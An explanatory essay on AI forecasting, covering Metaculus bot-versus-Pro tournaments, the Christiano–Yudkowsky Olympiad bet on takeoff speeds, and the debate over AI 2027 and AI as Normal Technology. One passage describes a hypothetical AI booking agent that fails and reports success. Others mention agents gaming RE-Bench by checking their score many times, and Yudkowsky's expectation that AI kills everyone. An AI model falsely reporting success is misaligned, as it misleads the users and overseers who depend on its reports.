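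Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a test that avoids the old baseline. In each tournament, its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions as AI bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus compares a team of Pros with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The first four results below come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies, and the last from Metaculus's analysis of its spring tournament.

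| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly matched the Pros. The latest comparison had only 99 questions, so the bots could be slightly better than the Pros or still noticeably worse. Nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every individual bot. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. This fits Emil's view that bots are strongest where there are data, though Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

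The Metaculus result is the stronger evidence that AI has nearly caught up, because people and machines answered the same questions at about the same time. It also makes the frozen baseline a less convincing explanation for the ForecastBench result. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that another one-off round would only produce a new baseline that also goes out of date. It wants a continuous contest in which real decision-makers supply the questions and participants can update their forecasts.

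There is much less evidence that organisations have changed how they forecast. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has added machine forecasts to its expert survey without replacing the experts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts from three AI companies, with the experts' own forecasts alongside for six of the events. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports, but says it always keeps people involved in client work. So far this looks more like the world Emil expected. However, AI reached parity only a few months ago, and Dana expected analysts to lose their jobs after AI clearly beat human forecasters, which it has not yet done.

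## Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad: the Christiano and Yudkowsky bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about what will come before a milestone, whereas Dana and Emil disagree about what will follow one. Both men expect AI to become powerful enough to remake the world, and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Christiano thinks weaker AI systems will transform the economy before AI becomes that powerful, while Yudkowsky thinks the economy will look fairly normal until just before then.

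In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts differed. They chose whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won, but the result did little to settle their disagreement about the economy.

### Two pictures of the years before powerful AI

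Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. He adds that this earlier AI would already affect growth and military power almost as much.

Yudkowsky had already argued against a gradual view of AI progress in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next.

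In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online discussion, Yudkowsky replies that a system can have most of the necessary parts without having most of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have nearly all of the human brain design but almost none of the human impact. Similarly, a chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more, and grows if each produces 1.001. He expects AI to cross a similar threshold, either when a system becomes truly general or when it becomes good enough at improving itself. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage.

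They also disagree about how much AI the economy can absorb. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and bureaucracy hold back growth more than a shortage of ideas does. For example, scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano thinks AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and power lines, and that some countries would allow this even if others did not.

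Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the 3 to 4 per cent that was normal when he and Yudkowsky spoke, output takes around twenty years to double.

Christiano calls this outcome a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The name can mislead because, as AI Impacts notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" in *Superintelligence* for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Christiano has also said that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky objects that this is true only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence. If one counts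 forward from 2021, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he does.

Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could feel sudden to people living through it. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a simple example in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 1 and measures time from the start of the first year in which total output doubles.

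| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and any growth in human output would take it past double, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. But someone looking at the figures in year −3 would see nothing unusual. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before it. The test clearly separates the two pictures, but only a few years before Yudkowsky expects the world to end.

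### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted a test that would come sooner. He complained that Yudkowsky didn't say in advance what he expected, but kept claiming afterward that events such as the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, had proved him right. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Until the end approaches, both men would forecast by extending current trends, so they would often make the same predictions.

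Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant. Christiano expected it to rise smoothly, perhaps doubling every year from a starting point below $10 million. Yudkowsky would win if it jumped. But Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt the tool slowly, which would hide a jump in its ability, and Yudkowsky pointed out that competition might keep its income far below its real value. Yudkowsky thought Codex might stagnate for five years or take a massive leap in two, so he would only bet against Christiano's specific forecast.

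A bet on economic growth had a different problem, because Yudkowsky could not win it until the world was ending. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of the future Christiano expected.

Each sometimes misjudged what the other expected. Yudkowsky had guessed that Christiano would give higher odds than his own to ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or to someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano replied that he did not expect there ever to be many such programmers, and did not expect such a model until after people had faced the main dangers of AI.

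The Olympiad came up later, in the comments on the published transcript. Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. Christiano first put the chance of Olympiad gold in 2024 at about 1 per cent, then gave less than 4 per cent by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. He said they now had two early signs to watch for, which he called a "pretty bare portfolio": large increases in output would point to Christiano's world, and quick success at the Olympiad would point to his own.

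Christiano then looked at past Olympiads and found that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He raised his forecast for an AI winning gold to 8 per cent and put the chance of one solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms in early 2022, with credibility rather than money at stake. Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent, that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad could win gold at that Olympiad.

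### How much a gold medal could prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that the first gave to the result, divided by the probability that the second gave. Taking the forecasts as exactly 16 and 8 per cent:

Gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

No gold: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favour

Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would put 67 per cent of their trust in Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, and 48 per cent if none did. Christiano expressed the same stakes in bits, where gaining one bit doubles the odds that someone is right. Yudkowsky would gain one bit from a gold medal, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit otherwise.

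This calculation compares Christiano and Yudkowsky as forecasters. The bet provides weaker evidence about their views of the economy. One reader of Christiano's post said he would multiply the odds by only about 1.05 after a gold medal, which would move an even split to 51 against 49. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

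Christiano's forecast was only loosely tied to his picture of the economy. After learning more about the problems and medal cutoffs, he doubled his probability of gold from 4 to 8 per cent without changing that picture. The same factor of two separated him from Yudkowsky, who was at 16 per cent. Another reader thought most people who worked in deep learning would go even higher. If one of them shared Christiano's picture of the economy but gave gold a 30 per cent chance, a gold medal would favour that person over Yudkowsky by nearly two to one.

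Christiano nevertheless expected to change his mind substantially if AI won gold. He said his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 per cent. This implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. On the same assumptions, a failure to win gold would have lowered his probability only from 30 to about 28 per cent. He also said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from 25 to 40 per cent.

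His reason for the first change was that gold would suggest engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does. But he also gave reasons to discount the result. He had never worked on theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in it, so a jump there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, where his argument for smooth progress is strongest. Theorem proving also had little economic value, so the result could not show whether AI would attract huge investment before it became very powerful.

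### An earlier surprise on the MATH benchmark

A few months after Christiano set out the terms, AI exceeded another mathematics forecast by a wide margin. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped create MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021, when the best system scored 6.9 per cent, he launched a contest that offered professional forecasters prize money for predicting future scores. They expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025.

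The forecast for 2025 surprised Steinhardt, because most people would score below 50 per cent and he had said that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him. Google announced a score of 50.3 per cent in 2022, on the day the first forecasts came due. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had entered the contest, and his forecast missed by more than the group's. Steinhardt had also paid a separate team of experienced forecasters for a 2026 prediction, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by then.

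Google's system, Minerva, reached that impressive score early, and with much less understanding than a person would need to earn it. A student who scored as well would usually know how to check a calculation and explain why a method works. Minerva was a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It had no calculator and made arithmetic mistakes. The MATH benchmark grades only the final answer, so Minerva could also get credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

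The contest also covered robustness, tested by whether image-recognition systems could resist pictures subtly altered to fool them. Progress there was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected. Anyone who had known the MATH result a year in advance and concluded that AI would be ahead of schedule everywhere would have been wrong about robustness.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had taken the Olympiad in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI reported that it had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs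 for the company.

Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model, which also worked in ordinary language within the time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs, so its result has stronger independent support than OpenAI's. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points, one short of gold, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language and some solutions took up to three days. Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit.

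There was some doubt about whether the OpenAI result met the exact terms of the bet. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final terms required an AI built before the Olympiad. Christiano asked that a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, follow his definition. The market later resolved to "yes", and a comment on his original post says that he confirmed the outcome.

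How AI won gold matters as much as the medal. Christiano had worried that specialised programs could solve most geometry problems and some inequalities mechanically, and so win gold in a lucky year without much reasoning. Wei said OpenAI had not used narrow, task-specific methods. If that is right, the result is stronger evidence of general reasoning ability than the bet required, and gives more reason to expect AI to improve at other work.

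Other details are closer to what Christiano expected. In the 2021 discussion he had said that if an AI won gold, there was a 20 per cent chance that it would solve all six problems. He suggested that Yudkowsky might say 50 per cent, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump quickly past human level. Yudkowsky never adopted that figure. If he had, the fact that the systems solved only five problems would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) and reduced Yudkowsky's overall advantage from 2 to 1.25. Both systems failed on problem 6, the hardest by the rule Christiano had set, so the result did not count against his separate 4 per cent forecast.

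After the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post said they had lost track of the models behind the disagreement. The reader suggested that people had confused the belief that powerful AI was far away with the belief that it would arrive smoothly, because Christiano seemed to hold both. Someone can hold either belief without the other. For example, a person who expects several years of visible economic upheaval and then powerful AI by 2030 would have had no reason to bet against an early gold medal. Christiano may therefore have been wrong mostly about timing.

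Some people thought success in mathematics would mean much more. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another bettor argued that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, it would have little that was fundamental left to learn. Olympiad gold does not meet that condition, since dozens of teenagers win it every year. The solutions to open problems that changed de Neufville's mind in 2026 come closer, but they do not help settle Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about the economy.

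### What AI revenue adds

World output was still growing at about 3 per cent a year when AI reached gold-medal standard. This does not favour Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano also expected ordinary growth until AI was much more capable.

AI companies' revenue may be more informative. Suppose that, on the sudden picture, annual AI revenue just before the jump is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were taking in $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025, which is about 58 per cent of the way through that range, measured in tenfold steps. On the sudden picture, then, there was only a 42 per cent chance of revenue getting so high without a jump. If it was certain to get there on the gradual picture, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour, which is slightly more than Yudkowsky gained from the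 Olympiad.

Defenders of the sudden picture reject the starting assumption, arguing that a theory about what happens when AI becomes truly general implies nothing about how much earlier systems will earn. Yudkowsky's statements in 2021 partly support them. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without having become truly general, and he could imagine AI companions alone becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. But when Christiano described a world in which AI investment and revenue had reached trillions of dollars before any sudden jump, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

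## Saturated benchmarks: where the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree and part

*AI 2027*, by Thomas Larsen, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both appeared in April 2025. Their authors hold very different views of the long-term future. At a workshop that July, members of both groups, including Larsen and Kapoor, looked for a disagreement about the next few years, as Christiano and Yudkowsky had done before their bet. After two days, the participants had not found one that was strongly held.

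The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then drafted a joint essay for the two groups, which Asterisk published later in 2025. Both groups thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagree about what would follow.

### Two pictures of the coming decade

In *AI 2027*, AI capabilities begin to surge in early 2027, when a leading AI company builds systems that can do all of its coding. The authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps through superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He also said that a detailed story can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true.

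Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they reject the view of it as something like a separate species. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and adapt to them. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Adoption then starts with individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

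Each of these stages has its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. In another post, *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. *AI 2027* also expects continuous progress, but expects it to accelerate dramatically around the time AI fully automates AI research.

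### What the joint essay agreed on

The two groups would count the benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 as saturated only if a single AI system, without special adjustment for each test, outscored the best humans on them. They thought this could happen even on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests named for AGI. But they called it only "possible" and gave no probability, so they would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen by 2028.

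They were firmer about early 2029, when they expected people would still do most jobs, AI would not be able to discover new science independently, and the world would look basically as it did in 2025. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, but for different reasons.

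| Shared expectation | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some of these scores are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | High scores do not show that the real work is easy to automate |
| Early 2029 will look much like 2025 | Strong AGI is probably a few years further off | Strong AGI is not coming any time soon |
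| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | A fix will probably take much longer |
| Strong AGI deployed within a decade would not be a normal technology | This will more likely than not happen | If it happened, the normal-technology view would have failed |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen "only barely" agreed with the forecast for early 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years, which implies that strong AGI is unlikely in that time.

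The essay therefore contains two milestones. The groups roughly agree about when benchmarks will be saturated but, much like Anna and Ben, disagree about what the world would be like afterwards. They also agree that strong AGI would change the world drastically if it arrived soon, but disagree about whether it will arrive soon after benchmarks are saturated.

### What a high score leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor think most current benchmarks have poor construct validity. An AI system might outperform every person on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They can therefore accept a score as correct without inferring from it that the system can do the job.

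A test that works well for people can be misleading when an AI system takes it. People who have the skills a test covers usually have others that it leaves out. For example, someone who can fix difficult bugs in unfamiliar code can normally also find out what the customer wants the program to do, so an employer doesn't need to test for that. AI systems learn differently, so they may have the first skill without the second.

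Benchmark scores can also hide how bad the failures are. The joint essay gives the example of an AI system told to book a flight to Paris. Suppose that it and a human travel agent each get 98 bookings out of 100 right. The travel agent's two mistakes are flights that leave earlier than the customer would have liked. When the AI system fails, it gets lost on the airline's website, books nothing and reports that it has succeeded. A benchmark that counted correct bookings would give them the same score, but a customer would have good reason to prefer the travel agent. For this reason, both groups thought AI might still be unsuitable in 2029 for work where mistakes are very damaging and hard for a person to catch.

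Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the gap between scores and usefulness is important but smaller, and that some benchmarks are much better evidence than others. They give particular weight to RE-Bench and to HCAST, a set of software and research tasks, because their tasks resemble the work of AI companies. If AI can automate that work, they expect it to help close the remaining gaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can close the gaps inside a laboratory. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think that building strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world. Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to settle disputed claims, which take two years to resolve. Developers learn which decisions were wrong only when the disputes end, and the insurer gives the system more cases only after it has done well on a few. If the system needs four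 rounds of this, the process will take eight years, however quickly the developers write code.

One reader of the joint essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they were assuming that AI will always need so much experience. If researchers found a way for an AI system to learn to book complicated trips from 10 examples instead of 10,000, the need for real-world feedback would hold it back much less. The reader also pointed out that the world is already full of sensors and deployed AI systems that supply data. Learning from fewer examples would help more with travel bookings than with the insurance disputes, where even ten examples take two years to produce.

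The groups also disagree about what full automation of AI research would do. Both expect that, before strong AGI, automating one part of the work will leave a bottleneck elsewhere. Suppose AI does 70 per cent of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes at most about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). At 95 per cent the limit is 20 times, and at 100 per cent people no longer limit the speed. *AI 2027* therefore expects the largest acceleration when AI takes over the last part. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, would remain even then.

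### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, tried to estimate the gap in months between AI saturating RE-Bench and a company having a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task in AI research. The company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy finishes tasks thirty times as fast as the best of those engineers. People may still choose the research priorities.

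METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, created RE-Bench. A typical person scores 0.66 after eight hours on its tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. They expected systems at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and to speed up progress in AI algorithms by only 5 to 60 per cent compared with 2024.

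They then listed the abilities such a system would still lack and estimated how long each would take to develop at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
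| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All of this at the scale and speed of a superhuman coder | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
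| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest of Lifland's gaps comes from time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. He estimated that a system that had just saturated RE-Bench would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people about 2.7 hours. The next stage requires tasks of about 90 hours, five doublings away. At a median of three months per doubling, that takes 15 months, close to the 18 his full simulation gives.

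The model then shortens the total, because AI would speed up the research as it improved. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from more computing power. Lifland estimated AI would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast by the end, so overall progress would be (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, times as fast. If the speed-up starts at 1.1 and rises according to their formula, his 42.5 months of progress take about 28 calendar months, before the model's other adjustments.

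With all of these adjustments, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Once they allowed for factors outside the model, the dates became 2028, 2030 and 2033.

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for the saturation of RE-Bench, from September 2025 to January 2031. Almost all of their disagreement was about what would follow. FutureSearch thought that AI would master month-long tasks slightly sooner than Lifland, but its estimates for the other gaps add up to 61.9 months, compared with his 24.5.

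In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz says feedback loops are the biggest source of disagreement between FutureSearch and the other forecasters. RE-Bench lets participants check their score while they work. AI agents checked 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts 3.4 times, so some of the agents' success may have come from trying many small changes and keeping the best. Real projects rarely offer such a check. Schwarz argues that if people take six months to finish a task, developers will struggle to build an AI that can do it in much less than six months, because they may need that long to produce examples or verify results. Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this argument, that the real world limits the pace of change.

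Lifland replies that an AI system able to complete very large coding projects must already have learned to cope with poor feedback, so most of this gap would have closed by then. But he admits that benchmark progress has repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work have been smaller than he expected. His 80 per cent interval for this one gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

### Criticisms of the model

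*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, is the best-known criticism. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted saturation in 2026. But titotal found that their simulation never used the curve and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. With a maximum of 1.4, it would never have reached 1.5, and when titotal let the data determine the maximum, RE-Bench appeared to be almost saturated already.

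Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the assumed maximum, saying that a fit that levels off at about 0.5 makes no sense when the test's reference solutions score 1. They also thought it reasonable to adjust a curve by judgement, but agreed that they should have made the adjustment clear. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. METR's data on time horizons, which became available after they had started on the model, could serve much of the same purpose.

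The critique also calls an assumption about how time horizons grow poorly justified. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case, if the first doubling took 4.5 months, an infinite series of doublings would take 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), after which the AI could complete tasks of any length. This assumption matters less in the model that starts from RE-Bench, which needs only about five doublings. If the first takes three months, the assumption shortens the total from 15 months to about 12.

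The research speed-ups matter more, since titotal found that Lifland's median would be about four years later without them. When applied to earlier years, the speed-up formula implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported an error in the speed-up code that had moved the model's median by about nine months. In their example, the code made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, instead of the 1.87 times they had intended.

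There is also little evidence for the sizes of the gaps, because they concern abilities that no AI system had at the time. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, is that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. One participant replied that earlier benchmarks had usually been obviously far from superhuman coding, but conceded that people once thought an AI that could solve chess would have to be an AGI.

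To show how little past data can settle, titotal drew six curves through METR's results, each with a plausible story behind it. The curves' predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that their model was still the least bad one available and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response to the dispute, agrees with some of the criticisms but says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

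Lifland's May 2025 update moved his median within the model from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80 per cent interval from February 2026 to 2095. That range gives little support to any particular year. The model is more useful for locating the disagreement, because it assigns a number of months to each way RE-Bench differs from real work, and these estimates differ most for the kinds of work that benchmarks measure worst.

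### Two high scores in 2026

By September 2026, part of the shared forecast about benchmarks seemed to have come true early. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same OpenAI model two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Under this harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number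 came from a harness, not the model* notes that this was 34 points above its best score under the Standard harness.

TNW also criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

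OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that Sol could solve long-standing mathematical problems but scored so low on these games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

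ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The other harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra has saturated both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of that mathematics benchmark. It reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

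The result also contradicted the test designers' prediction that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, the median among ordinary members of the public who completed the level, on 96 per cent of levels. The joint essay had set a higher standard for saturation, the performance of the best humans, so even a score of 99.9 per cent does not quite show that the standard has been met.

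Both groups can find support in the two scores. A 37-point difference for the same model fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ability depends on a system's environment as well as on the system. But they were thinking mainly of organisations and the physical world, which are much harder to change than a harness. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen can point out that a software change removed most of the difference. If many of the other obstacles to useful AI can also be fixed with software, the gap between benchmarks and real work could close quickly.

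The shared forecast about science may be more likely to be wrong than the one about benchmarks. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By July 2026 OpenAI had credited Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics. If the solution is correct and people contributed little beyond the question, both groups were probably too cautious, at least about mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics is unusual because researchers can check a proof without running an experiment or getting feedback from customers.

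### Where the two groups stand now

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts earlier. They now forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*. An Automated Coder is a lesser milestone than strong AGI, but a mid-2028 median still makes it harder for Kokotajlo to expect an ordinary world in early 2029, which he had only barely accepted before.

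The project also compares events with its scenario, and in February 2026 it judged that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By summer, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of that speed, it would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. Both men's medians for an Automated Coder are later than this, so they evidently expect the rest of the scenario to unfold more slowly.

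Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their basic view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had come round to it because GPT-5 disappointed them might not quite understand it. Their thesis is about how societies absorb technology, so a single weak model does little to support it, and a strong model such as Astra does little to refute it. This is consistent, but it means that benchmark scores can hardly test their view and other evidence is needed.

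Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI has become better at long tasks. In May 2026, writing with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they still thought the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help. Benchmarks cannot practically cover such work, so they recommend "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give AI a long real-world task and examine closely what it does.

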